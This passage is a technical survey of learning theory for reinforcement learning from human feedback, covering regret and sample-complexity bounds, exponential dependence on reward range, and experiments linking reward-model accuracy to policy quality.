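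D² measures how well the reference policy's responses cover the reward class, and it is of order d for linear rewards with a well-chosen reference policy. The first stage has to estimate every reward to within about β for the intermediate policy to give each response a probability within a constant factor of the best policy's.

With B = 1, D² = L = 10, ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first stage needs about 27,000 comparisons and the second about 270,000, ignoring constants and other logarithms. With β = 0.01, each stage needs about 2.7 million. The first stage grows a hundredfold when β falls tenfold, whatever accuracy the developer wants.

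### From √T to logarithmic regret

The two-stage bound depends on how well the reference policy covers the rewards. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed this condition with optimism. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response and plays the best penalised policy for the result. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after T rounds is of order

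d·log(NT)/β,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is a version of the eluder dimension that also counts how large each surprise is.

In the standard proof, the regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses. A typical bonus shrinks as 1/√t, so the sum grows as √T. With the KL penalty, the regret is at most a constant times the sum of the squared bonuses, divided by β. The squared bonuses shrink as 1/t, so their sum grows only as log T. Optimism ensures that the regret depends on errors on the learner's own responses, which are the ones it collects data about. This result doesn't contradict the √T lower bounds for dueling bandits, because those bounds concern the reward without the penalty.

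Ignoring constants, the logarithmic bound is smaller than the usual √(d·L·T), where L is now log(NT), only once T exceeds dL/β². If d and L are both 10, this threshold is 10,000 rounds for β = 0.1, 1 million for β = 0.01 and 100 million for β = 0.001. The proof assumes that the learner sees noisy numerical rewards. The paper states that known techniques extend the proof to comparisons but doesn't carry this out.

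### Greedy sampling

A learner may not need to explore deliberately if the KL penalty is strong enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves logarithmic regret for an algorithm that learns from comparisons and uses neither optimism nor pessimism. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that maximises the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. This is close to XPO without the added term.

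The proof uses the formula for π*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be the best gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Samples from the reference policy therefore cover every candidate to some extent. The regret is of order

e^(1/β)·d·log(NT),

where d is again a version of the eluder dimension, here for reward differences.

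The factor e^(1/β) is about 2.7 for β = 1, but 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ for β = 0.01. Xie and colleagues' example with two responses suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid such a factor, because if the better response is exponentially rare under the reference policy, neither of the two samples is likely to be that response. The two papers thus agree that passive sampling is enough when the penalty is strong but can fail badly when it is weak.

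The corresponding theorem for a fixed dataset gives explicit constants. Suppose the dataset is drawn from the reference policy, with ε = 0.01 and log(N/δ) = 10, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The theorem then requires about 120,000 comparisons for β = 1 and 8 × 10¹³ for β = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues prove the same rates for preferences that no reward function can represent, where the goal is to find the equilibrium of a game with a penalty on both players. The best earlier rates for that case were √T and 1/ε². In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six actions and five features, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. All the simulations used β = 1, so they don't show how greedy sampling performs when the penalty is weak.

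*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves still faster rates by evaluating only the response that the learned reward ranks highest. The learner then only has to get the top of the ranking right. This can happen much earlier than getting the probability of every response right, which is necessary to match the best penalised policy. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a constant however long it runs. The exponential rate for fixed datasets, described earlier, uses the same measure.

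These rates require the best response to beat every other response by at least a fixed margin on almost every prompt, for every reward function in the class. Near-ties between responses, which also slow RL-LOW, violate this condition. The regret doesn't describe what users see during training, because the learner still samples from its randomised policy to collect comparisons.

### Reward classes that don't contain the true reward

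All these results assume realizability. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for numerical rewards and instead assumes that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. The paper's optimistic algorithm uses larger bonuses to allow for this error, and its regret bound gains terms that depend on ζ. When ζ = 0, the bound reduces to the logarithmic one.

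The squared-error formula indicates how much such an error can reduce performance even with unlimited data. A policy based on a reward that is off by at most ζ falls short by at most ζ²/β. With ζ = 0.05, this bound is 0.025 per round for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.01. In the second case, the ordinary bound of 2ζ = 0.1 is tighter. A strong penalty therefore also makes the learner less sensitive to a wrong reward class.

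The algorithm needs ζ as an input, but a developer can't measure ζ without knowing the true reward. The condition is also strict, because the error has to be small even on responses that no sensible policy would produce. For longer episodes, the theorem assumes without proof that the algorithm's confidence bounds hold.

### Bonuses computed from past comparisons

XPO's added term depends on the reference policy's responses, not on which kinds of responses people have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that bonuses defined by averages over a policy's responses are hard to estimate from limited data. A learner can then abandon rarely tried responses too early.

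Their method, DEPO, reuses the information matrix V of the linear algorithms. It computes features for each response by averaging the last-layer outputs of a frozen language model over the response's tokens and projecting the result to fewer dimensions. It gives a pair of responses with feature difference ψ a bonus proportional to the usual uncertainty, √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). DEPO adds this bonus to the reward difference that the policy implies and favours policies with a high resulting win probability.

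The bound on regret, measured in win probability, improves when the comparisons cover the feature directions well. It assumes that rewards are linear in the features and that every round provides expected information of at least some γ > 0 in every direction. Feature differences have length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d. With d = 100 and the largest possible γ, 0.01, the uncertainty √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) falls to about 0.1 after 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

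Under this assumption, every pair of policies that the algorithm might use already provides information in all directions, so an exploration bonus is less necessary. The assumption is hard to satisfy with a weak penalty, because policies then become nearly deterministic and their responses differ in few ways. In practice, DEPO rescales the bonus by its typical size in recent data instead of using the width from the theory. Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO outperformed other exploration methods on their benchmarks.

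### The base model as a computational limit

A learner that needs few comparisons may still need a lot of computation, because it may have to generate a huge number of responses before it finds one worth asking about. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the amount of feedback and the amount of computation separately. They consider loglinear policies and a learner that can find responses only by sampling from the model. The learner receives numerical rewards, but their main algorithm extends to comparisons.

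The number of samples depends on how well the base model π_ref, which serves as the reference policy, covers the best penalised policy π*. The coefficient C* measures this coverage as the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y. If the base model produces an excellent response one time in a million and π* produces it half the time, C* is at least 500,000. Coverability differs from C* in allowing any distribution in the denominator.

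For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least 1/β³ features, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm has to draw at least order

min(C*, e^(1/(2β))) samples

on some problem, unless it asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses. With β = 0.05, the second term is about 22,000, and with β = 0.02 it is 70 billion. In the hard problem, only one hidden response has a high reward. The learner can either sample from the base model until that response appears or search through exponentially many settings of the policy's weights. The data requirement has no such limit, since XPO needs only about d²/ε² rewards for these policies, ignoring constants, logarithms and the reward range.

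Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards and a number of samples polynomial in C*:

1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for rewards only when it finds a pair whose feature difference is still uncertain.
2. It fits a reward to these data and samples new responses that the fitted reward favours. To do so, it draws responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. Where the first step left too much uncertainty, it sets the estimated reward difference to zero.
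3. It asks for the rewards of the new responses, fits the reward again and repeats the second step.

With rewards between 0 and R_max, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it uses

T_data = R_max²·d²/(β·min(ε, β)) rewards and C*·(R_max²/β²)·T_data² samples.

For R_max = 1, d = 10, β = ε = 0.1 and C* = 1,000, that is 10,000 rewards but 10¹³ generated responses, with the same omissions. After training, the policy still needs about C* samples from the base model for each response it gives.

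Changing only the training loss, as XPO does, can't achieve the same combination. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores only with policies from the loglinear class can't be both data-efficient and fast in general, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C* and e^(R_max/β). A better optimiser alone therefore can't make XPO's non-convex loss easy to minimise in general. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by sampling and filtering responses, which produces policies outside the class.

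The learner can need even fewer samples if it explores one token at a time, provided the best policy also has a loglinear form at each token. A coefficient for single tokens then replaces C*. In the earlier example of 100 tokens that are each 10% more likely, this lowers the ratio from about 14,000 to 1.1.

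## Exponential dependence on the range of rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the link constant κ in these bounds grows exponentially with R, the largest reward difference between two items that people might compare. It grows this fast because the preference curve is nearly flat at large differences. At a difference of 10, the worse item wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until that has happened a few times, we can't tell from the data whether the difference is 10 or 20.

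For the logistic curve, κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R). This equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the best item beats the worst, so a 99% win rate already gives a κ of about 101. The table shows how κ and κ² affect a count of d²/ε² = 10,000 comparisons (d = 10 and ε = 0.1), ignoring constants and logarithms.

| R | Best beats worst | κ | κd²/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 51,000 | 260,000 |
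| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 1.5 million | 230 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 220 million | 4.9 trillion |

The comparison counts for LPbRL, REGIME, P2R and FREEHAND include the factor κ², which appears as 1/γ² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The count for the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues includes only κ. The counts for XPO and χPO include e^(4R), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for R = 10.

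The factor usually enters the proofs when they convert error in win probabilities into error in reward. Verdicts measure win probabilities, so a proof first bounds the error in these and then divides by the slope of the curve. In the worst case, this multiplies the error by κ and the number of comparisons by κ². For a single pair, κ² is too pessimistic, because verdicts are also less noisy where the curve is flat. Their variance is p(1 − p), which equals the slope, so the variance of the estimated reward difference after n comparisons is about κ/n. Estimating a large difference to accuracy ε therefore takes about κ/ε² comparisons.

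### Estimating every reward or finding a good policy

Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model". It is unavoidable when estimating a large difference in reward from direct comparisons, but finding a good policy may not require estimating how bad the bad responses are.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 9 and 10, and the learner has to choose between the last two. If it compares each of them with the first, the response with reward 9 loses about once in 8,100 comparisons and the response with reward 10 about once in 22,000. The learner needs about 110,000 comparisons of each before the difference between their win rates is twice its typical error. If it compares the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons give the same confidence.

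A large difference makes such a direct duel easier, because the learner only needs to find out which response wins more than half the time. The tabular algorithm PPS uses duels of this kind. When outcomes are deterministic and returns differ by at most 10, its constant C₀ is about 0.05, so the factor 1/C₀² is about 400 rather than 22,000 or its square.

XPO, by contrast, always draws one of its two responses from the reference policy. If that policy is much worse than the current one, the current policy wins nearly every comparison even when it is far from the best. A better proof can't then remove the exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes which responses people compare.

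### Comparing against an improving policy

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, treats a response as a single action and assumes Bradley–Terry verdicts with rewards between −R/2 and R/2. It works in about R stages, each with its own fixed comparison policy, called the sampler:

1. In the first stage, the sampler is the reference policy.
2. In each round of a stage, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, and a judge compares them.
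3. It refits the current policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler.
4. At the end of the stage, a random choice among the stage's policies becomes the next sampler. After the last stage, this choice is the output.

If r_π(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the reward that a policy π implies, the bonus is proportional to the average of

σ(r_π(x, y) − r_π(x, y′)),

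with y drawn from π and y′ from the sampler. XPO's bonus favours a high implied reward instead. Because SE-POPO's bonus is a win probability, the proof can bound each stage's regret in win probability without dividing by the slope.

The conversion back to rewards uses the following lemma. If y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, and y* is the best response, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R·(P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)).

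If the sampler's response has a reward 10 lower than the best response's, the best response beats it 99.995% of the time, while a response that improves the reward by 1 or less beats it at most 73% of the time. This gap of 27 percentage points is easy to detect, so a policy that wins almost as often as the best response must have improved the reward by more than 1. That policy may still be far from the best, but it becomes the next sampler, which makes the next set of comparisons more informative. After about R stages, the sampler is within 1 of the best response on most prompts, and the lemma then bounds the remaining shortfall.

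The algorithm needs about

d·R⁷·L/ε² comparisons,

ignoring constants and other logarithms, where L is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. To see where R⁷ comes from, let e = √(dL/T) be the average error in win probability after a stage of T rounds. By the lemma, each stage fails to make the required progress on a fraction of prompts of order R·e, which adds up to R²·e over R stages. The final policy can lose up to R on each of these prompts, so its shortfall is of order R³·e. Reducing this to ε takes R⁶·dL/ε² rounds per stage, and there are R stages.

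With d = L = 10, R = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is 1 billion comparisons, with the same omissions. The constant 20 in the lemma would by itself multiply this by 400. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, well below κ², which is 490 million. But for R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, more than the 23,000 for κ², and between R = 2 and R = 21, R⁷ is larger than κ itself. The theorem therefore improves on the κ² bounds only when some responses are overwhelmingly better than others, as when a question has a single correct answer.

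### The assumption of linear preferences

The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the KL penalty is very weak and that the best policy's divergence from the reference policy is bounded. It also assumes that the win probability, not the reward, is linear in d features of the prompt and the two responses. A table with one feature for every pair of responses to each prompt meets this condition after rescaling, but d is then the total number of pairs.

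Linear rewards don't generally produce linear preferences, because the logistic function is nonlinear. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace d with a more general coefficient related to the eluder dimension, but they don't calculate it for any class. For linear rewards, the earlier bound on the eluder dimension of logistic preferences was about (κ/4)²·d. If their coefficient were equally large, the bound would again contain a factor of κ². The theorem therefore proves polynomial growth for linear preferences, but not for the linear reward models of the earlier sections.

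### Experiments with the comparison policy

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in three iterations, using another reward model as the judge. The table shows final win rates with this judge and scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that uses a different judge and adjusts for length.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
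|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 |

The differences are small, and the experiment used a simplified algorithm that drew both responses from the current policy, left out part of the bonus and switched off the rest in the third iteration. The experiment also didn't vary the range of rewards, so it doesn't test whether the number of comparisons grows polynomially with that range.

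A separate experiment with iterative DPO tests the choice of comparison policy more directly. The final model beat the initial one 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. The average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 with both responses from the current policy and −2.63 with one from the initial model. (The published table lists these rewards in the opposite order, but the accompanying text and the main results imply this one.) A win rate against a weak opponent changes little once it is near 90%, even if the responses continue to improve.

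With a weak KL penalty, however, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration, as it can in online DPO. XPO's guarantee holds for any fixed comparison policy, so a developer who already has a strong model could use it instead of the reference policy. SE-POPO is for developers who don't already have a strong model.

### Using the slope where it matters

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, take a different view and attribute the exponential factor to loose proofs. They study linear rewards with features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B, so rewards can differ by up to 2B. In each round, their algorithm M-AUPO shows the judge a set of responses to rank. One version chooses responses whose pairs have high values of

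(slope at the estimated difference) × (squared uncertainty of the difference).

If two pairs are equally uncertain, one with an estimated reward difference of 0 counts about 38 times as much as one with a difference of 5. The algorithm therefore tends to avoid comparisons with predictable results.

The proof divides the rounds into two groups, although the algorithm treats them all alike. In warm-up rounds, the difference between some pair of responses is still very uncertain, and the proof uses the worst-case slope. In all other rounds, the chosen response is at most 1 worse than the best one, so the relevant slope is at least about 0.2, however large R is. Only the warm-up rounds contribute an exponential factor, and their number is limited. For pairs, the shortfall after T comparisons is of order

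d/√(2T) + d²·e^(6B)/T,

ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of B. The first term has no exponential factor and dominates for large T. The bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues similarly confines κ to a lower-order term.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first term requires 5,000 comparisons. With the same omissions, the second requires about 400,000 for B = 1 and about 10¹⁶ for B = 5. B = 5 corresponds to R = 10, for which the older form κ²d²/ε² gives only 4.9 trillion. With B = 1, the first term exceeds the second only when ε is below about 0.001. The exponential factor therefore does not affect the long-run rate, but it still increases the number of comparisons needed for moderate accuracy.

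Lee and colleagues say that most existing analyses can use the same technique without changing the algorithm. But M-AUPO can choose both responses in a pair, so the technique doesn't help a learner that must always compare with a much worse response.

Their first term also shrinks when judges rank more responses. With K responses per round it becomes d/√(KT), so rankings of eight require a quarter as many rounds as pairs. They prove a lower bound of order d/(K√T), but the proof uses rewards that shrink towards zero as T grows. These rewards stay on the steep part of the curve, so the lower bound doesn't show whether a wide range necessarily requires many more comparisons. Their simulation doesn't test a wide range either, because the true weights have length at most 1.

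### A similar factor from the KL penalty

A bound can also depend on the range of rewards through the KL penalty, as the earlier bound for greedy sampling does. For rewards between −B and B, the online proof in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* contains a factor of e^(2B/β), which is about 22,000 when B = 5 and β = 1.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies greedy sampling with a KL penalty and bounded rewards. Its regret after T rounds is of order

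(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT),

ignoring constants and the allowed probability of failure, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. This removes the eluder dimension from the bound of Wu, Yang and colleagues but keeps the exponential factor. The same factor appears when the learner sees numerical rewards, so it isn't caused by the flat ends of the preference curve. Choosing closer pairs would therefore not remove it.

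Like SE-POPO, DEPO measures regret in win probability. However, Zhang and colleagues derive DEPO's bonus from a confidence interval for the reward difference, and the width of that interval still depends on κ.

### Fixed datasets

SE-POPO's remedy requires new comparisons, so it can't be applied to a fixed dataset. Suppose a dataset compares the responses with rewards 9 and 10 against the response with reward 0, 1,000 times each. In about 84% of such datasets, both responses win every time, and the learner can only guess which is better. Any method needs a number of comparisons exponential in R to choose reliably from data of this kind. The dataset covers both responses equally well, so a guarantee based only on coverage can't avoid the exponential factor.

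Other datasets are more informative. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the large-sample error of the maximum likelihood estimate for linear rewards. This error depends on the average slope over the dataset, with more weight on pairs whose features differ more, rather than on the smallest slope. For a single feature with weight 10, the most informative pairs differ by 0.24 in the feature. Their rewards differ by 2.4, and the better item wins 92% of the time. Each such comparison gives about 97 times as much information about the weight as a comparison of items that differ by 1. Including pairs of intermediate difficulty in a dataset can therefore reduce the problem.

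Comparisons of single actions also help if the dataset contains them. Zhan and colleagues use them to keep κ from growing with episode length.

Sawarni and colleagues propose recording how long each decision takes, because people tend to decide faster when one item is clearly better. In their model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of the two items. With the threshold set to 1, the first item wins with probability σ(2r), where r is its reward minus the second item's, and the average decision time is tanh(r)/r. The first item almost always wins when r is 5 or 10, but the average time is 0.2 when r is 5 and 0.1 when r is 10. If each decision is scored 1 when the first item wins and −1 when the second wins, r equals the average score divided by the average time.

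Their estimator starts with rough estimates of the rewards and decision times, then refits the rewards with a loss that is insensitive to small errors in those estimates. For linear rewards, its error grows polynomially with the size of the reward, even if nobody chose the pairs to be informative. If all 10,000 comparisons in a dataset have a reward difference of 5, the paper's large-sample formulas give a typical error in the estimated difference of 0.74 from verdicts alone and 0.02 with decision times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses decision times, to adapt a reward model to people whose preferences were not in its training data.

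The main analysis of Sawarni and colleagues assumes that the threshold and the time spent taking in the two items are known. They allow for small errors in that time, but note that it may depend on the text in language tasks. Reading two long answers could take up most of the recorded time. Their experiments used synthetic data and images.

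## Error bounds computed from the data and the trained model

A developer with a trained reward model might prefer a guarantee calculated from the comparison data and the model's parameters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to provide one in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. (This group did not design PbOP or SE-POPO. The journal's record dates the paper to 2026, but the PDF's header says March 2025.) They object that nobody can compute the existing bounds for nonlinear rewards, because these contain the complexity of the function class, the unknown true parameters or an error that never vanishes. FREEHAND's bound has the first two problems, and a bound by Zhu and colleagues has the third.

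### An error that more data doesn't remove

The main results of Zhu and colleagues are for linear rewards, but an appendix extends their estimation bound to a reward r_θ that depends smoothly on d parameters θ. The parameter vector has length at most B. The gradient of the reward, which records how fast it changes with each parameter, has length at most b₁. The matrix of second derivatives has norm at most b₂, which is 0 for a linear reward. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the bound is

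‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + (κb₂ + b₁b₂B)·B²).

The first term under the root shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, but the second doesn't contain n. With rewards between −1 and 1 (so κ is about 9.5), B = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.1, and ignoring the constant C, the bound stays above 1 even with infinite data. Rewards in this example differ by at most 2, so the bound gives little information. Zhu and colleagues left open whether the error can be made to vanish.

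The second term comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which has two parts. The first depends on the gradients of the reward and helps to identify the parameters. The second multiplies the second derivatives of the reward by the surprise in each verdict (the result, 1 or 0, minus its predicted probability). Zhu and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which the contributions from all the surprises add up. At the true parameters, however, the surprises average zero and tend to cancel. In a small simulation by Chen and colleagues, averaged over 100 runs, the second part shrank roughly as 1/√n.

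### The covariance of reward gradients

For a nonlinear reward, the difference between the two trajectories' reward gradients takes the place of the difference in features:

gᵢ(θ) = ∇r_θ(first trajectory) − ∇r_θ(second trajectory).

The gradient covariance Σ(θ) is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the dataset. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much information the data give about the least-covered direction in parameter space.

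Chen and colleagues use a toy reward with two parameters,

r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁θ₂x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and the true parameters are (1, −1.1). Comparing (1, 1) with (0, 1) tests the difference θ₁(1 + θ₂), which barely changes with θ₁ when θ₂ is −1.1. If half the comparisons are of this kind and half are between (0, 1) and (0, 0), λ_min is about 0.0025. Replacing the first kind with comparisons of (1, 0) and (0, 0) raises it to 0.5. With θ₂ = 0.5, the original pairs would have given 0.31, so how informative a pair is depends on the parameters themselves. This doesn't happen with linear rewards.

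### From the true parameters to the learned ones

The proof has four steps:

1. The learned parameters θ̂ fit the verdicts at least as well as the true ones, θ*. A Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood turns this into an inequality between the noise in the verdicts and the curvature.
2. The proof splits the troublesome part of the curvature in two. Its value at θ* averages out as n grows, and its change between θ* and θ̂ is at most proportional to the distance between them.
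3. Writing x for the estimation error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ, this gives, for large n and ignoring constants and logarithms,

   x ≤ κ√(d/n) + κKx²/λ_min^(3/2),

   where K grows with d and with the second and third derivatives of the reward.
4. A second version expands around θ̂, so that Σ(θ̂) replaces Σ(θ*). The developer can compute Σ(θ̂), but the noise term becomes larger.

The inequality in step 3 allows two ranges of error. For example, if the inequality is x ≤ 0.1 + x², then x is either below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. The lower range shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem excludes the upper range by requiring B to be so small that no two parameter vectors are that far apart.

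The shortfall of the greedy policy is then at most 2b₁x/√λ_min. No pessimism is needed, because a positive λ_min means that the data cover every direction. But the eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4b₁², so the smallest is at most 4b₁²/d. Even with the best possible data, the theorem therefore needs about

κ²d²/ε² comparisons with the true parameters, or κ²d³/ε² with the learned ones,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 84, the smallest possible κ of 4 and ε = 0.1, these are about 11 million and 950 million. Making the bound computable costs a factor of d.

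### Two algorithms and an experiment

The offline algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, but allows only parameters at which every eigenvalue of Σ(θ) is at least a chosen target. It then trains a policy on this reward with a standard method. The constraint excludes parameters about which the data provide little information. If it also excludes the true parameters, the first step of the proof fails.

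The online algorithm chooses new comparisons as well:

1. It fits the reward to the existing comparisons.
2. From the available pairs, it selects those that most increase the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance at the current parameters.
3. People label these pairs, and the algorithm refits the reward with the target set to half the current smallest eigenvalue.

There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 pairs out of 10,000, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair that raises the eigenvalue most. The theorem assumes independent samples, but pairs chosen in response to earlier verdicts are not independent, so the proof would need an extension to cover this algorithm.

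The main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Chen and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons from the task's built-in reward and trained a reward model with 84 parameters, a count consistent with a network with two hidden neurons. They started with 100 comparisons and added 50 more, chosen either at random or by the online algorithm. The table shows how well each model did on all 10,000.

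| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons | 73.4% | 0.57 |
| 100, plus 50 random | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| 100, plus 50 selected | 96.4% | 0.99 |

A robot trained on the last model also came closer to the performance of one trained on the true reward. The improvement is large for 50 comparisons, but the table doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated runs. The experiment tests only the selection rule, because 150 comparisons are far too few for the bound to apply.

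### What the conditions rule out

The bound requires λ_min to be positive. Each comparison adds information along only one direction, so with fewer comparisons than parameters, some direction gets no information and λ_min is 0. A reward model with 8 billion parameters would need at least 8 billion comparisons, about 300 times the 26 million in the curated Skywork dataset.

For many networks, λ_min is 0 for any dataset. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. The reward of every trajectory is therefore constant along this direction in parameter space, so λ_min is 0. A bias in the output layer also makes λ_min 0, because it cancels in every comparison. The HalfCheetah model omits that bias. ReLU networks also violate the assumption of smooth derivatives.

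Finding a good policy doesn't require this much information, because the policy depends on the rewards, not on the individual parameters. Chen and colleagues defend the condition with an example of a linear reward in which λ_min is 0 and pessimism fails badly. The best trajectory never appears in the data, and its reward depends entirely on a weight that no comparison measures. But if that weight were −1 instead of 1, the unseen trajectory would be the worst, and pessimism would do well with the same data. Coverage of the best policy is enough for Zhu and colleagues' linear guarantee.

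The limit on B is also severe. For the 84-parameter model with b₁ = 1 and second derivatives of at most 0.01, B must be below about 0.007 even with the best possible data, so any two candidate reward functions differ by at most 0.014 on any trajectory. In general, the condition forces the gradient to vary by less than b₁/d over the parameter space, which is about 1% of b₁ for this model. The theorem therefore covers only rewards that are almost linear in their parameters. It also requires a minimum number of comparisons, which grows as d⁶ and is at least 2 billion for this model.

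The condition can hold for a linear layer on frozen features, where the limit on B disappears. However, Zhu and colleagues' bound already vanishes in that case if the regularisation term is set to zero, which is possible when λ_min is positive. For the earlier example with 4,096 features, κ of about 9.5 and ε = 0.1, the new bound requires at least 150 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is 4,096 times the 37 million calculated earlier, because the new bound requires accuracy in every direction.

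The claim that the bound places no restriction on complexity is also doubtful. The bound avoids covering numbers, but it still restricts complexity through the number of parameters and the limits on the derivatives. To compute the bound, a developer would need derivative limits that hold for every parameter vector and every trajectory, not only for the trained model.

### Stability of the trained policy

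*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies the policy instead of the reward model. It uses algorithmic stability, a method from supervised learning. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes its results only slightly. If the algorithm is stable, performance on the training examples is a good guide to performance on new ones.

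In their setting, rewards are linear in known features, and the objective includes a KL penalty. The examples are n prompts, and the learner receives the true reward of every response. The analysis therefore bounds the number of prompts the learner needs, but not the number of comparisons, and it leaves out the error of a learned reward model.

With exact rewards, the true parameters give the best policy on every prompt, but other parameters may do equally well on the training prompts and worse on new ones. Li and colleagues prove that if the prompts' features vary in every direction, enough prompts identify the true parameters exactly. Otherwise, they assume that the part of any feature vector outside the directions covered by the training prompts shrinks as 1/n. The shortfall is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

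The paper describes this bound as dimension-free because d doesn't appear in it, but the bound contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. If features have length at most 1 and the prompts cover k directions, that eigenvalue is at most 1/k, so the number of prompts the bound requires grows at least in proportion to k. For k = 1,000 and true weights of length at most 1, reducing the main stability term to 0.1 takes about 86 million prompts, ignoring logarithms.

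The analysis also covers the optimisation, which most bounds in this field treat as exact. Gradient ascent reaches the 1/√n rate after n² steps, and the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, reaches it after n⁴. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps for the first and a trillion for the second. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank at the predicted rate as n grew, and kept shrinking with more steps.

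### Held-out accuracy

In practice, developers set some comparisons aside and measure how often the reward model predicts the annotator's choice. With 1,000 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of the model's function class or number of parameters. But the estimate applies only to pairs like the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that may be quite different.

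Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. This reference judge labelled about 22,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller judges, some that give only a verdict and others that reason first. They then used each smaller judge to train policies to write stories through online DPO.

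The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in five of the eight settings. Within one training run of a reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

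The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the reversal. The reference judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured stories from judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges 52.5% of the time, which is too close to half to be conclusive. The high ratings also didn't reflect a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run had the same opening line.

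In a broader comparison with similar results, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

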